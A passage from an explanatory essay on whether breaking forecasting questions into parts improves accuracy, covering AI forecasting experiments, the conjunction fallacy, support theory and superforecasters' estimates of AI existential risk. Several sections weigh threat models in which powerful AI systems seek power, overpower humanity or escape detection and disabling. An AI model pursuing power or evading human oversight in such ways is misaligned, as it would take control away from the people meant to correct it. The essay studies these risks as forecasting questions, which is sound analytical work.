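Decomposition also had little chance to help on these questions. The models scored only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. One question asked whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier, and splitting that into parts doesn't help without a weather forecast.

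Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found a small benefit with newer models that could search the web. They used 500 questions on topics such as court cases, regulation and international diplomacy. For each one, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions, and GPT-5 researched and answered them. Gemini 3 Pro then read this material and made a final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only the original research. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the forecasts that used smaller questions scored better 94.4% of the time.

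The benefit may have come from extra research rather than from decomposition itself. The smaller questions led to more research, most of it two days later, and the researchers did not test whether the same amount of research would have helped as much without those questions. Gemini also used the smaller forecasts as background information instead of multiplying them, so the final probability was still an overall judgement.

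With decomposition, the forecasts became better calibrated but slightly worse at distinguishing questions that ended in yes from those that ended in no. If decomposition gave the model a deeper understanding of each question, we would expect it to get better at telling them apart. The smaller questions may instead have corrected a general tendency to give probabilities that were too high. On the full set of 1,499 questions, models that didn't use the smaller questions gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the events happened.

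*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure called AuditForecast. An AI agent first finds a suitable statistical model and calculates a base probability. It then lists relevant facts that the model leaves out and gives each a number to multiply the odds by. For example, a base probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and a fact that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 4, or 33%. The agent has to merge facts that share a cause so that it does not count the same evidence twice.

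On 831 questions that closed in April and May 2026, GPT-5.4 did better with this procedure than when it searched the web, discussed the evidence and chose a probability. On questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, its Brier score improved from 0.103 to 0.087, and it also beat the market's probabilities. But the procedure changed GPT-5.4's research and calculations as well as how it combined evidence. Many of the questions were also about financial prices, for which economists already have good formulas.

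Cao and colleagues tested the combining rule separately on 37 events. Multiplying the odds gave a Brier score of 0.0764, while letting the model combine the same factors by overall judgement gave 0.0815. This is the most direct comparison of a mechanical rule with judgement in these experiments. The rule did better, but the difference is too small to be convincing with only 37 events. Removing the check for overlapping facts worsened the score by about as much, to 0.0824.

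*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both a chain and a list of routes. The system looks for causal paths to an outcome, multiplies the scores for the links in each path, removes paths that overlap too much, and combines the rest by the rule for independent routes. It then averages the result with the language model's direct estimate, giving the paths more weight when it has found more and stronger ones. *CHAIN* reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods. Since the final answer includes a direct estimate, this result supports combining the two approaches more than replacing one with the other. The link scores also partly measure how recent and relevant the evidence is, so multiplying them differs from multiplying a forecaster's conditional probabilities.

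### A forum review and its critics

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post reviewing this research, argues that the evidence for multiplying probabilities is weak. It relies mainly on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how little research in the previous 25 years had compared decomposition with direct forecasts. They wrote that many proposals for decomposition were an "act of faith", or that people had adopted it because it leaves a record others can inspect. They also warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering so many questions tires people. The reviewer added that most of the successes involve series of figures, which have little in common with a chain of probabilities for a yes-or-no event.

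The post's original title criticised decomposition more directly. After a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method was just as weak, the reviewer changed the title but still thought the theoretical objections counted against decomposition. Another reader thought that whether decomposition helps must depend on the question, since it clearly helps someone estimate the mass of the Earth. Every decomposition also stops at parts that the forecaster has to judge directly, and some of these will be easier to judge than others.

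A reader on another forum, where the review appeared as *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, suggested that sports betting already supports the method. One can estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup by estimating its chance of winning each match and combining the results. Like the businesses in Kaufman's example, bookmakers can take their probabilities from records, here of thousands of matches, and they know from the tournament's rules which matches a team must win.

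Other readers explained why experiments might overstate or understate the benefit of decomposition. Decomposition makes people think for longer, so it could appear to help even if the structure itself does not. The extra research in Bosse and colleagues' study creates the same problem for AI systems. Decomposition could also appear less useful than it is when someone else chooses the parts, because this might keep people from dividing the problem in the way they find natural and take up time they would have spent on better questions. The limited evidence does not support this second concern. Henrion and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they chose the parts or were given them. In a small trial by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who made their own breakdowns did slightly worse than 11 who were given one, but the difference was not significant.

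The reviewer proposed a new experiment in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, with each forecast randomly assigned to be direct or decomposed. Together they could finish 70 forecasts in under six hours, but that sample would reveal only a very large effect. Bosse and colleagues answered 500 questions both ways and still could not be sure that a difference of 0.009 wasn't due to chance. If decomposition helps people by a similar amount, the experiment would need many hundreds of questions.

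### From almanac questions to rare events

Even a much larger experiment of this kind would provide little evidence about very small probabilities. The Brier score is nearly the same for a forecast of 2% as for one of 0.2%. Another scoring rule would not solve the problem, because events that unlikely would still rarely happen.

The experiments on quantities avoid this difficulty because each estimate can be checked against a known answer. MacGregor and Armstrong thought their results might extend to very small numbers, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year. They reasoned that people confused by billions may be equally confused by one in a hundred million. They did not test such cases, but decomposition would probably help with botulism, because a person could divide the annual number of deaths by the population. No such count exists for the end of civilisation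 or the revival of a frozen brain.

The best reason to expect breaking a question up to help with rare events is that direct estimates of them may be very inaccurate, as they were for most of the larger almanac quantities. But people could judge many parts of the almanac questions from everyday knowledge, whereas the steps in a forecast about transformative technology often concern laws, institutions or machines that do not exist yet.

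Forecasters can partly check whether their question is suitable for breaking up. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend asking about 20 people for both direct estimates and estimates of the parts, then comparing how much the answers vary. If the answers calculated from the parts vary more than the direct ones, they advise using the direct ones. Agreement does not prove accuracy, since everyone may share the same mistake, but strong disagreement about a step is good evidence that the step is no easier to estimate than the original question.

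Some steps of a long forecast may pass this test while others fail it. Cryonics organisations have records that bear on Hanson's first two steps, but whether a future civilisation would want to revive anyone may be as hard to judge as whether cryonics will work. Dividing the question about revival into five more steps would help only if people knew a good deal more about each step.

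## Does the form of the breakdown push the answer up or down?

The way the parts of a question are arranged can bias a forecaster's answer, even if the forecaster knows something about every part. Critics disagree about the direction. Yudkowsky thinks that chains make events look too unlikely, while Karnofsky thinks that missing steps make unusual plans look too likely to work.

Both can be right about the same chain. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four steps 70%, which multiply to 24%. If they have underestimated how much each success helps the next, and each step should be 90%, the total should be 66%. If they have also overlooked a fifth condition that has only a 20% chance of being met, the total should be 13%. The low step estimates pushed the forecaster's total down, while leaving out the fifth condition pushed it up by in effect treating that condition as certain.

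Some mistakes also have opposite effects in a chain and in a list of routes.

| Mistake | Chain of likely steps | List of unlikely routes |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster pulls every probability towards 50%. | Too low | Too high |
| The parts tend to happen together, but the forecaster treats them as independent. | Too low | Too high |
| A necessary condition is missing. | Too high | Too high |
| A route to the event is missing. | Too low | Too low |

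Hickman's forecast about Xi Jinping is an example of the error in the top right-hand cell, because she gave too much probability to many unlikely ways he could lose his post.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

The psychological case for multiplying is that people are bad at directly judging how likely a combination of events is. The best-known example is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. This can't be right, because whenever both are true, each is true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the rule this violates perhaps the simplest law of probability.

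Their most famous question describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. According to Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011), 85% of respondents chose the feminist bank teller.

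Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking each person to rank a list of statements that included only one of the two descriptions. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the average ranks among 86 people, which were 3.3 out of five for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the plain bank teller, where 1 is the most likely. Nobody could have compared the two descriptions, so this misunderstanding cannot explain the whole effect.

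Tversky and Kahneman found the mistake much less often, though, when they asked how many people out of a group would fit each description. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found that fewer people made the mistake when they had a small incentive to answer correctly.

Forecasters also commit the conjunction fallacy. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which one group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability. Yudkowsky concludes that extra details can make a prediction seem more plausible while making it less probable, and he invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's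 predictions. This is compatible with his objection to chains, because people can find a detailed story too convincing as a whole and still give its steps probabilities that are too low.

The bias also affects bets with known odds. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, suppose 90% of the marbles in a bag are red and you put each marble back after drawing it. The chance of drawing red seven times in a row is 48%. If only 10% are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven draws is 52%. People's estimates tend to stay too close to the chance of red on a single draw, which is 90% in the first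 case and 10% in the second.

One explanation is that people average probabilities when they should combine them differently. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone. Reading the phrase as "A or B, but not both" did not explain the error. The pattern looked like averaging. Someone who averages 70% and 10% gets 40%, although the chance of at least one of the events must be 70% or more. Averaging would also explain the judgments about Linda. She seems very likely to be a feminist and very unlikely to be a bank teller, so averaging puts the combination somewhere in between.

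Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that experience with the individual events helped people tell more likely combinations from less likely ones, but people still overestimated the probability of both. Forecasters can't simply apply a standard correction. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and events that caused one another with events that did not, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

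Someone who averages the probabilities of five steps, each 60% likely, would give the whole story about 60%, but multiplying them gives 8%. So when a chain gives a much lower answer than a direct estimate, the chain may be right. This argument for the chain is strongest when the forecaster has a detailed story in mind. A bare question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, has no details to inflate the estimate, although many people will answer it by imagining a particular scenario.

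### What people leave out and what they spell out

Engineers use diagrams called *fault trees* to list the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, with a final branch for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch would be responsible. For some of them, the researchers had removed several major branches. "All other problems" now included the missing causes, so people's estimates for it should have risen by the full probability of those causes. The estimates rose far less, and people gave much of the missing probability to the causes they could still see. Car mechanics made the same mistake as students. When the researchers split one branch into two, people judged its causes to be more important.

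Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) turned this pattern into a general account in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a certain amount of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The probability that someone gives to A rather than B is then

s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling out what a description includes can increase its support, which produces the *unpacking effect*. For example, suppose "civilisation collapses this century" has a support of 1 and "civilisation survives" has a support of 9, so the judged chance of collapse is 10%. Someone then replaces "collapses" with nuclear war, a pandemic, AI and other causes, which have supports of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 2.5, so the judged chance of collapse rises to 2.5/11.5, or 22%. If they also spell out the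 ways civilisation could survive, and its support rises from 9 to 15, the judged chance of collapse falls to 14%, although they have learned nothing new about the world at either step.

The theory does not imply that 10% was correct. The longer description may have improved people's estimates by reminding them of pandemics. But listing only the ways an event could happen usually raises a forecaster's estimate, and listing only the ways it could fail to happen usually lowers it. A chain often lowers the estimate, because every step draws attention to another way the event might not happen.

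The number of categories on a form can also change the forecast, even when the evidence stays the same. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's estimates lean towards giving every category on a list an equal share. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives before 2035, but moves halfway towards equal shares. If "before 2035" is one of three periods on the form, they will give it about 22%. If three of six periods fall before 2035, they will give those three a total of 30%.

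Splitting probability equally between the answers to a yes-or-no question gives each 50%, and this habit could pull the estimate for every step of a chain towards 50%.

Philip Tetlock found the unpacking effect among specialists. In experiments he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts estimated the chances of several possible futures for a country, then considered more detailed scenarios within each. The more scenarios they considered, the more total probability they assigned, until the totals exceeded 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas were more susceptible than those who relied on one big theory, even though they were generally better forecasters. They could imagine how almost any scenario might come about. Forecasters who follow Karnofsky's advice to consider many perspectives should therefore check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

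Random error can produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose a forecaster estimates probabilities by recalling or imagining cases, and misclassifies one case in ten. An event with a true probability of 5% will seem to have a probability of 14%, because the forecaster wrongly counts a tenth of the many cases in which it did not happen. If they divide the event into five separate possibilities of 1% each, each will seem to have a probability of 10.8%, and the total will be 54%, about eleven times the true figure. The same error rate lowers the estimate for a chain of likely steps. If five steps each have a 99% chance, the true product is 95%, but each step will seem to have an 89.2% chance, and the forecaster's product will be 56%.

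### When survival is the chain

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's forecast suffers from this problem, and that reframing the argument so that survival requires many steps makes this easier to see. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he points out that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the shorter version with three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

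Carlsmith also asked how likely each thing was to go well, but Soares doesn't think this helps. In Carlsmith's wording, humanity survives if any one of the premises is false, so people who give moderate answers will conclude that survival is very likely. Answering 50% to each of six premises, for example, gives a 63 in 64 chance of survival. Soares says a fair test would include a list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. He suggests at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of disaster.

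Soares's own estimates differ from these but, by coincidence, lead to almost the same answer. For Carlsmith's three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, a total of 77%. He suspected that the six-premise version would give him a lower number, and it gave 69%. In this small test of how much the form matters, doubling the number of premises reduced his estimate by about a tenth. His three-premise total, by contrast, was more than 15 times Carlsmith's 5%, so most of their disagreement must be about AI and how people will respond to it. Soares also thought that both of his totals were probably too low, so the test may understate the effect of the form.

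Carlsmith's best reply was that humanity might not need all three of Soares's conditions. People could survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold and has a 40% chance otherwise. The overall chance of survival is then 22.5% + 77.5% × 40%, or 53.5%, more than double the 22.5% that comes from multiplying the three probabilities.

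He also argued that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying small probabilities is the right response. He thought forecasters need to choose steps that reflect how many separate things an event requires, without splitting any of them artificially, and that the three premises of his shorter version did this. Soares agreed that some arguments naturally have many necessary steps and others have many alternative routes, but he thought survival requires many steps and Carlsmith had treated it as having many alternative routes.

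Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report. He compared the problem to a board game in which players aim for a position that will probably win, such as a strong set of cards. For humanity, that position would be a stable world in which nobody can release a dangerous AI. Lifland worried that Carlsmith's premises lead people to ask whether one AI system, or one group of them, would take over, and that they may then forget how many companies and governments could build such systems. If 50 projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 64%. A probability above 90% for some of Carlsmith's premises might therefore be reasonable, even though it would feel overconfident to someone imagining a single project.

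Carlsmith agreed it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state in which nobody releases a dangerous system. But he thought asking about a good outcome in general would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse obedient AI. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were beyond the report's scope. He expected his estimate to rise from 30% for the six premises to about 35% or 40% for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Carlsmith's premises could produce a high number even for someone who favoured the other approach.

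### When any one success is enough

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also starts from survival but divides it into four alternatives, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive AI over the next few thousand years. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to shape their own lives.

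The chance of destruction is the product of the chances that each way of surviving fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate it from the estimates of several imaginary people.

| Chance that this saves humanity if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific obstacles | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
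| A ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| AI systems' goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Detecting and disabling dangerous systems | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of destruction** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable because each way of surviving faces serious problems. Companies and researchers keep making AI more powerful, a ban would have to stop everyone racing to build it, and powerful systems may compete with people for resources. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. With a 0.1% chance of failure each year, for example, the chance of going 2,000 years without a failure would be only 14%. They conclude that the risk of destruction is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that obstacles or a ban will stop dangerous AI would still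 need to be at least 75% confident that one of the other two ways would work if those failed to bring the risk down to 5%.

The disagreement between the strong optimist and the pessimist also looks much larger when measured by the probability of destruction than by the probability of survival. The pessimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does, but their estimates of survival differ only by a factor of about three (34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist). Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the 6,561 ratio to survival.

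Soares and Cappelen and colleagues both break down the chance of survival, but Soares lists conditions that must all hold, while Cappelen and colleagues list ways to survive, any one of which is enough. This difference pushes moderate answers in opposite directions. When three things each have an independent 60% chance of going well, humanity's chance of survival is 22% if it needs all three and 94% if it needs only one. Both structures may apply. AI systems might have safe goals only if Soares's three conditions hold, which would give that way of surviving a 22.5% chance. Replacing the alignment believer's 50% with this figure raises the chance of destruction from 21.6% to 33%.

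The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that Cappelen and colleagues may have left out important ways humanity could survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might hold one another in check, even if most of them did not share human goals and people had lost control of some. Adding a final category for every other way of surviving would not solve the problem, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Dung therefore treats their estimate as an upper bound on the chance of destruction. Since results like Carlsmith's are lower bounds, Dung recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

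This is a useful check, but the bounds are only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% both depend on rough guesses that could be far too high or too low, so using them as bounds would make the risk look more precisely known than it is. The two forecasts also cover different periods, since Carlsmith's ends in 2070 and the other spans thousands of years. A forecaster needs to use the same period and definition of catastrophe for both before comparing them.

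In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add a fifth way of surviving, in which several powerful AI systems restrain one another. Giving it a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's risk of destruction to 3.1%, while giving it a 10% chance would lower the pessimist's only from 66% to 59%. They also accepted that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubted that it exaggerates the risk much. They compared it with estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you have probably covered the likely reasons for staying away, even though there could be others.

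The comparison with parties is too reassuring, because people have seen many guests miss parties but nobody has seen a civilisation encounter extremely powerful AI. Even the mechanics in the fault-tree experiments, who had seen many cars fail to start, did not notice how much was missing from the list. In an earlier draft, Cappelen and colleagues mentioned several unusual ways of surviving, including rescue by aliens and humans merging with AI, but treated most of them as special cases of the four main ones. If a forecaster did not consider those cases when estimating a category's probability, adding them to the category afterwards does not correct the estimate.

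Other critics raised questions that rearranging the breakdown would not settle. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues show that AI systems might come into conflict with people, but not that the systems would destroy them. Countries also have conflicting goals, but they usually don't destroy one another. If this argument persuaded the believer in alignment to raise the chance of safe goals from 50% to 90%, the risk of destruction would fall from 21.6% to 4.3%. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries are partly restrained by fear of retaliation, which might not deter an AI far more powerful than humanity.

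Their framing also affects who has to prove what. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that most people assume humanity will survive and then look for ways it could be destroyed, whereas this approach assumes destruction and looks for ways humanity could survive. That can expose assumptions that optimists had never defended. But failing to prove that humanity will survive is not evidence that it won't, and the probability still has to be estimated from either starting point.

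### What to do when the two forms disagree

Suppose a forecaster identifies five steps that must all happen for a disaster to occur and gives each a moderate-sounding 60%. The chance of disaster is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The forecaster then identifies five safeguards that must all hold to prevent the same disaster and gives each of them the same moderate 60%. The chance that all five hold is also about 8%, so the chance of disaster is now about 92%.

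If both breakdowns are complete, a forecaster can't coherently leave all ten parts at 60%, because the resulting chances of disaster and of no disaster have to add up to 100%. To keep the 8% chance of disaster, the forecaster needs a 92% chance that all the safeguards hold, which means an average of about 98% for each. Keeping the 92% chance of disaster requires about 98% for each of the five steps instead. A 50% chance requires an average of 87% for all ten parts.

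Averaging 8% and 92% gives no information about the event. If the numbers of steps and safeguards are equal and every part has the same probability, the average is always exactly 50%, whether the event is a bridge collapse, an alien invasion or a civil war. If the forecaster had listed three safeguards instead of five, the second answer would have been 78% and the average 43%. The same tendency to give moderate probabilities pushes the first answer down and the second up, and nothing ensures that their average is the true value.

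The forecaster has to find out which parts are wrong. For each safeguard, they can ask whether its failure would by itself cause the disaster. A law against dangerous AI might fail while engineers still built safe systems. If the disaster follows only 20% of the time when at least one safeguard fails, its probability is 92% × 20%, or about 18%. For each step, they can ask whether the disaster could happen without it. If routes that avoid some of the steps add ten percentage points, the first answer also rises from 8% to 18%. The forecaster still needs evidence for both the 20% and the ten percentage points.

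They should also look for a cause that affects several parts. Carlsmith suggested making such a cause a premise in its own right, while allowing for disaster even if that premise is false. In his exchange with Soares, one candidate was how competently civilisation responds to danger. Soares pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a $10 trillion warning, and predicted that governments would still not ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Suppose a forecaster weighs this evidence and gives a 30% chance that the response to AI will be incompetent. If the risk of disaster is 80% in that case and 10% otherwise, the total is

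30% × 80% + 70% × 10% = 31%.

If the same forecaster were asked about survival instead, they would calculate 30% × 20% + 70% × 90% = 69%, so the two answers agree. Soares and Carlsmith could then argue about the 30% without first settling whether disaster or survival needs more things to happen.

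## What happened when forecasters answered both ways

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's overall estimate depended heavily on the number of premises and on which outcome they led to. Testing this requires asking the same people for the probability of each premise and of the final outcome. Good Judgment came close to doing so in 2022 and 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave it a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions.

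In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, each working alone, estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. They also gave an overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined. In May 2023, it reopened the questions and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

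| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable. | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power. | 13.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe. | 76.5% | 40% |
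| **Product of the six medians** | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Median of the forecasters' own totals** | 0.3% | 1% |

In May 2023, the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiplied to 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, while their medians for the last three multiplied to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his. They therefore thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would have the means and motive to build dangerous systems, but far less likely that such systems would overpower humanity.

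Ten of the original 21 forecasters counted as AI experts, and their median total was only 0.15%, so lack of expertise does not explain the low totals. But individual forecasters disagreed enormously. In the first round, their totals ranged from practically zero to 15%, and their answers on the fourth premise ranged from 0.001% to 100%.

### Why the medians do not multiply

The final total of 1% is about five times the product of the medians. A product of medians can differ from the median of the products even when everyone multiplies correctly, so this gap doesn't show that the chain pushed the superforecasters' answers down.

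When several people estimate a chain of steps, their median total can differ from the product of their medians for each step, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Ann gives two steps 90% and 20%, Ben gives them 20% and 90%, and Cal gives 20% to both. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. The median for each step is 20%, and those medians multiply to only 4%. If Cal gives 90% to both steps instead, the median total is still 18%, but the medians multiply to 81%.

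The superforecasters' first-round answers show the same effect. Twenty of them gave a probability for all six premises. Multiplying each person's six probabilities and then taking the median gives about 0.14%, whereas multiplying the group's median for each premise gives 0.9%, about six times as much.

The gap also changed direction. In September the product of the medians was three times the median total, and in May it was a fifth of it. The results therefore don't show that chains consistently produce low answers or high ones. Between the two rounds the forecasters talked to one another, new people joined and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is impossible to tell which of these caused the change.

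### What individual forecasters did

Individual answers are a better place to look for bias. Good Judgment asked the forecasters in a survey whether the product of their six probabilities differed significantly from the overall probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. It mentioned poor conditioning and a reluctance to give extreme probabilities as possible reasons for a difference.

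Seventeen of the 21 forecasters gave a single set of six probabilities and a definite total. For 13 of them, the total matches the product of the six probabilities, apart from small differences that rounding could explain. Those 13 probably calculated the total by multiplying, in which case it is not a separate estimate of the risk. The other four gave totals that differ from the product by more than rounding could explain.

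| Product of the six probabilities | Stated total |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

Three of the four forecasters put the total above the product, as Yudkowsky would predict, but the two largest gaps may have another explanation. The total for a chain can't be higher than the lowest probability in it, yet the forecaster who gave a total of 15% gave only 10% to the last premise. The forecaster with the 700-fold gap gave 7%, 5% and 6% to the last three premises and a total of 5%. Those three premise estimates look like guesses at the overall chance of disaster rather than conditional probabilities. Either forecaster may instead have included catastrophes in the total that the six premises don't cover.

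If they did forget to assume the earlier premises, they made the most extreme form of the mistake Yudkowsky warns about, and their totals reflect what they believed better than their products do. That would be evidence that long conditional questions confuse even practised forecasters, but it would not show how far a chain misleads someone who reads the questions correctly. The survey leaves only two people as evidence on that point, one whose total was nearly double the product and one whose total was a quarter below it.

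Forecasters also had trouble with some of the wording. One answered every question twice, for two meanings of "strategic awareness", and another gave the overall risk as "20% or around 0%".

Good Judgment asked the same superforecasters to estimate both the six premises and the whole question, and most of them seem to have let one answer determine the other. A better test would randomly assign each forecaster to estimate either the premises or the whole question.

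### Different dates and definitions

Good Judgment also asked about AGI without Carlsmith's premises. In May 2023 the median superforecaster put the chance of AGI existing at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI existed by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 6% chance that people would lose control of it and that humanity would be extinct or have lost most of its potential by 2200.

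That 6% is higher than the 1% for Carlsmith's chain mostly because only the 6% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. Multiplying it by the 40% chance of AGI gives 2.4%, which can be compared directly with the 1%.

The questions also cover different periods, with Carlsmith's ending in 2070 and the other in 2200. The superforecasters thought that if AGI came by 2070 it would probably come late, since 28 of the 40 percentage points they gave to its arrival by then fall after 2043. An AGI built in 2065 would have five years to cause a catastrophe under Carlsmith's question and 135 under the other. If about two-fifths of the risk up to 2200 falls before 2070, the 2.4% becomes 1%, and the difference in periods would explain the whole gap between the two answers. The question ending in 2200 also counts any loss of control over AGI, whether or not Carlsmith's six premises hold.

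Definitions matter even more in forecasts of when the technology will arrive. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 and AGI a 40% chance. The two figures are compatible because an APS system has to surpass people only at some tasks that bring power, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

Another group of superforecasters gave much lower figures a few months earlier. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave only 3.8% to transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Yet they gave a higher probability, 21%, to AGI by 2050 under a looser definition, which required only that the philosopher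 Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI existed.

Superforecasters' answers to roughly the same question about 2070 range from 3.8% to 80%. Differences in wording can easily produce a larger gap than any bias in the method, so anyone comparing a direct estimate with a step-by-step one has to check the wording first.

### Did splitting the question narrow the disagreement?

Good Judgment's forecasters mostly exchanged views with other superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran from June to October 2022, brought superforecasters together with specialists for four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

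The tournament split global risk into causes, including AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and also asked dozens of shorter-range questions. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the specialists gave 12% and the superforecasters 2.1%.

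Participants' accounts suggest that too little argument took place over the four months to show whether argument can settle such questions. One participant later wrote that "barely any arguing happened, at least in my subgroup", and thought people had put much less effort into the estimates than outsiders assumed. Another said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. A biologist who rated engineered diseases as more dangerous than the superforecasters did could not persuade them, partly because the rules limited what anyone could reveal about dangerous techniques. On AI, the same biologist copied everyone else's predictions.

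The long list of questions may also have influenced the answers. One participant, who dropped out, compared it to a push poll, a survey designed to plant an idea, because asking when some 60 things would cause extinction seemed to presume that the risk was substantial. The participant was describing the unpacking effect, but one person's impression can't show how much it moved the medians.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more concentrated exercise called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent a median of 31. They read background material, debated online and by video, and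 summarised each other's arguments.

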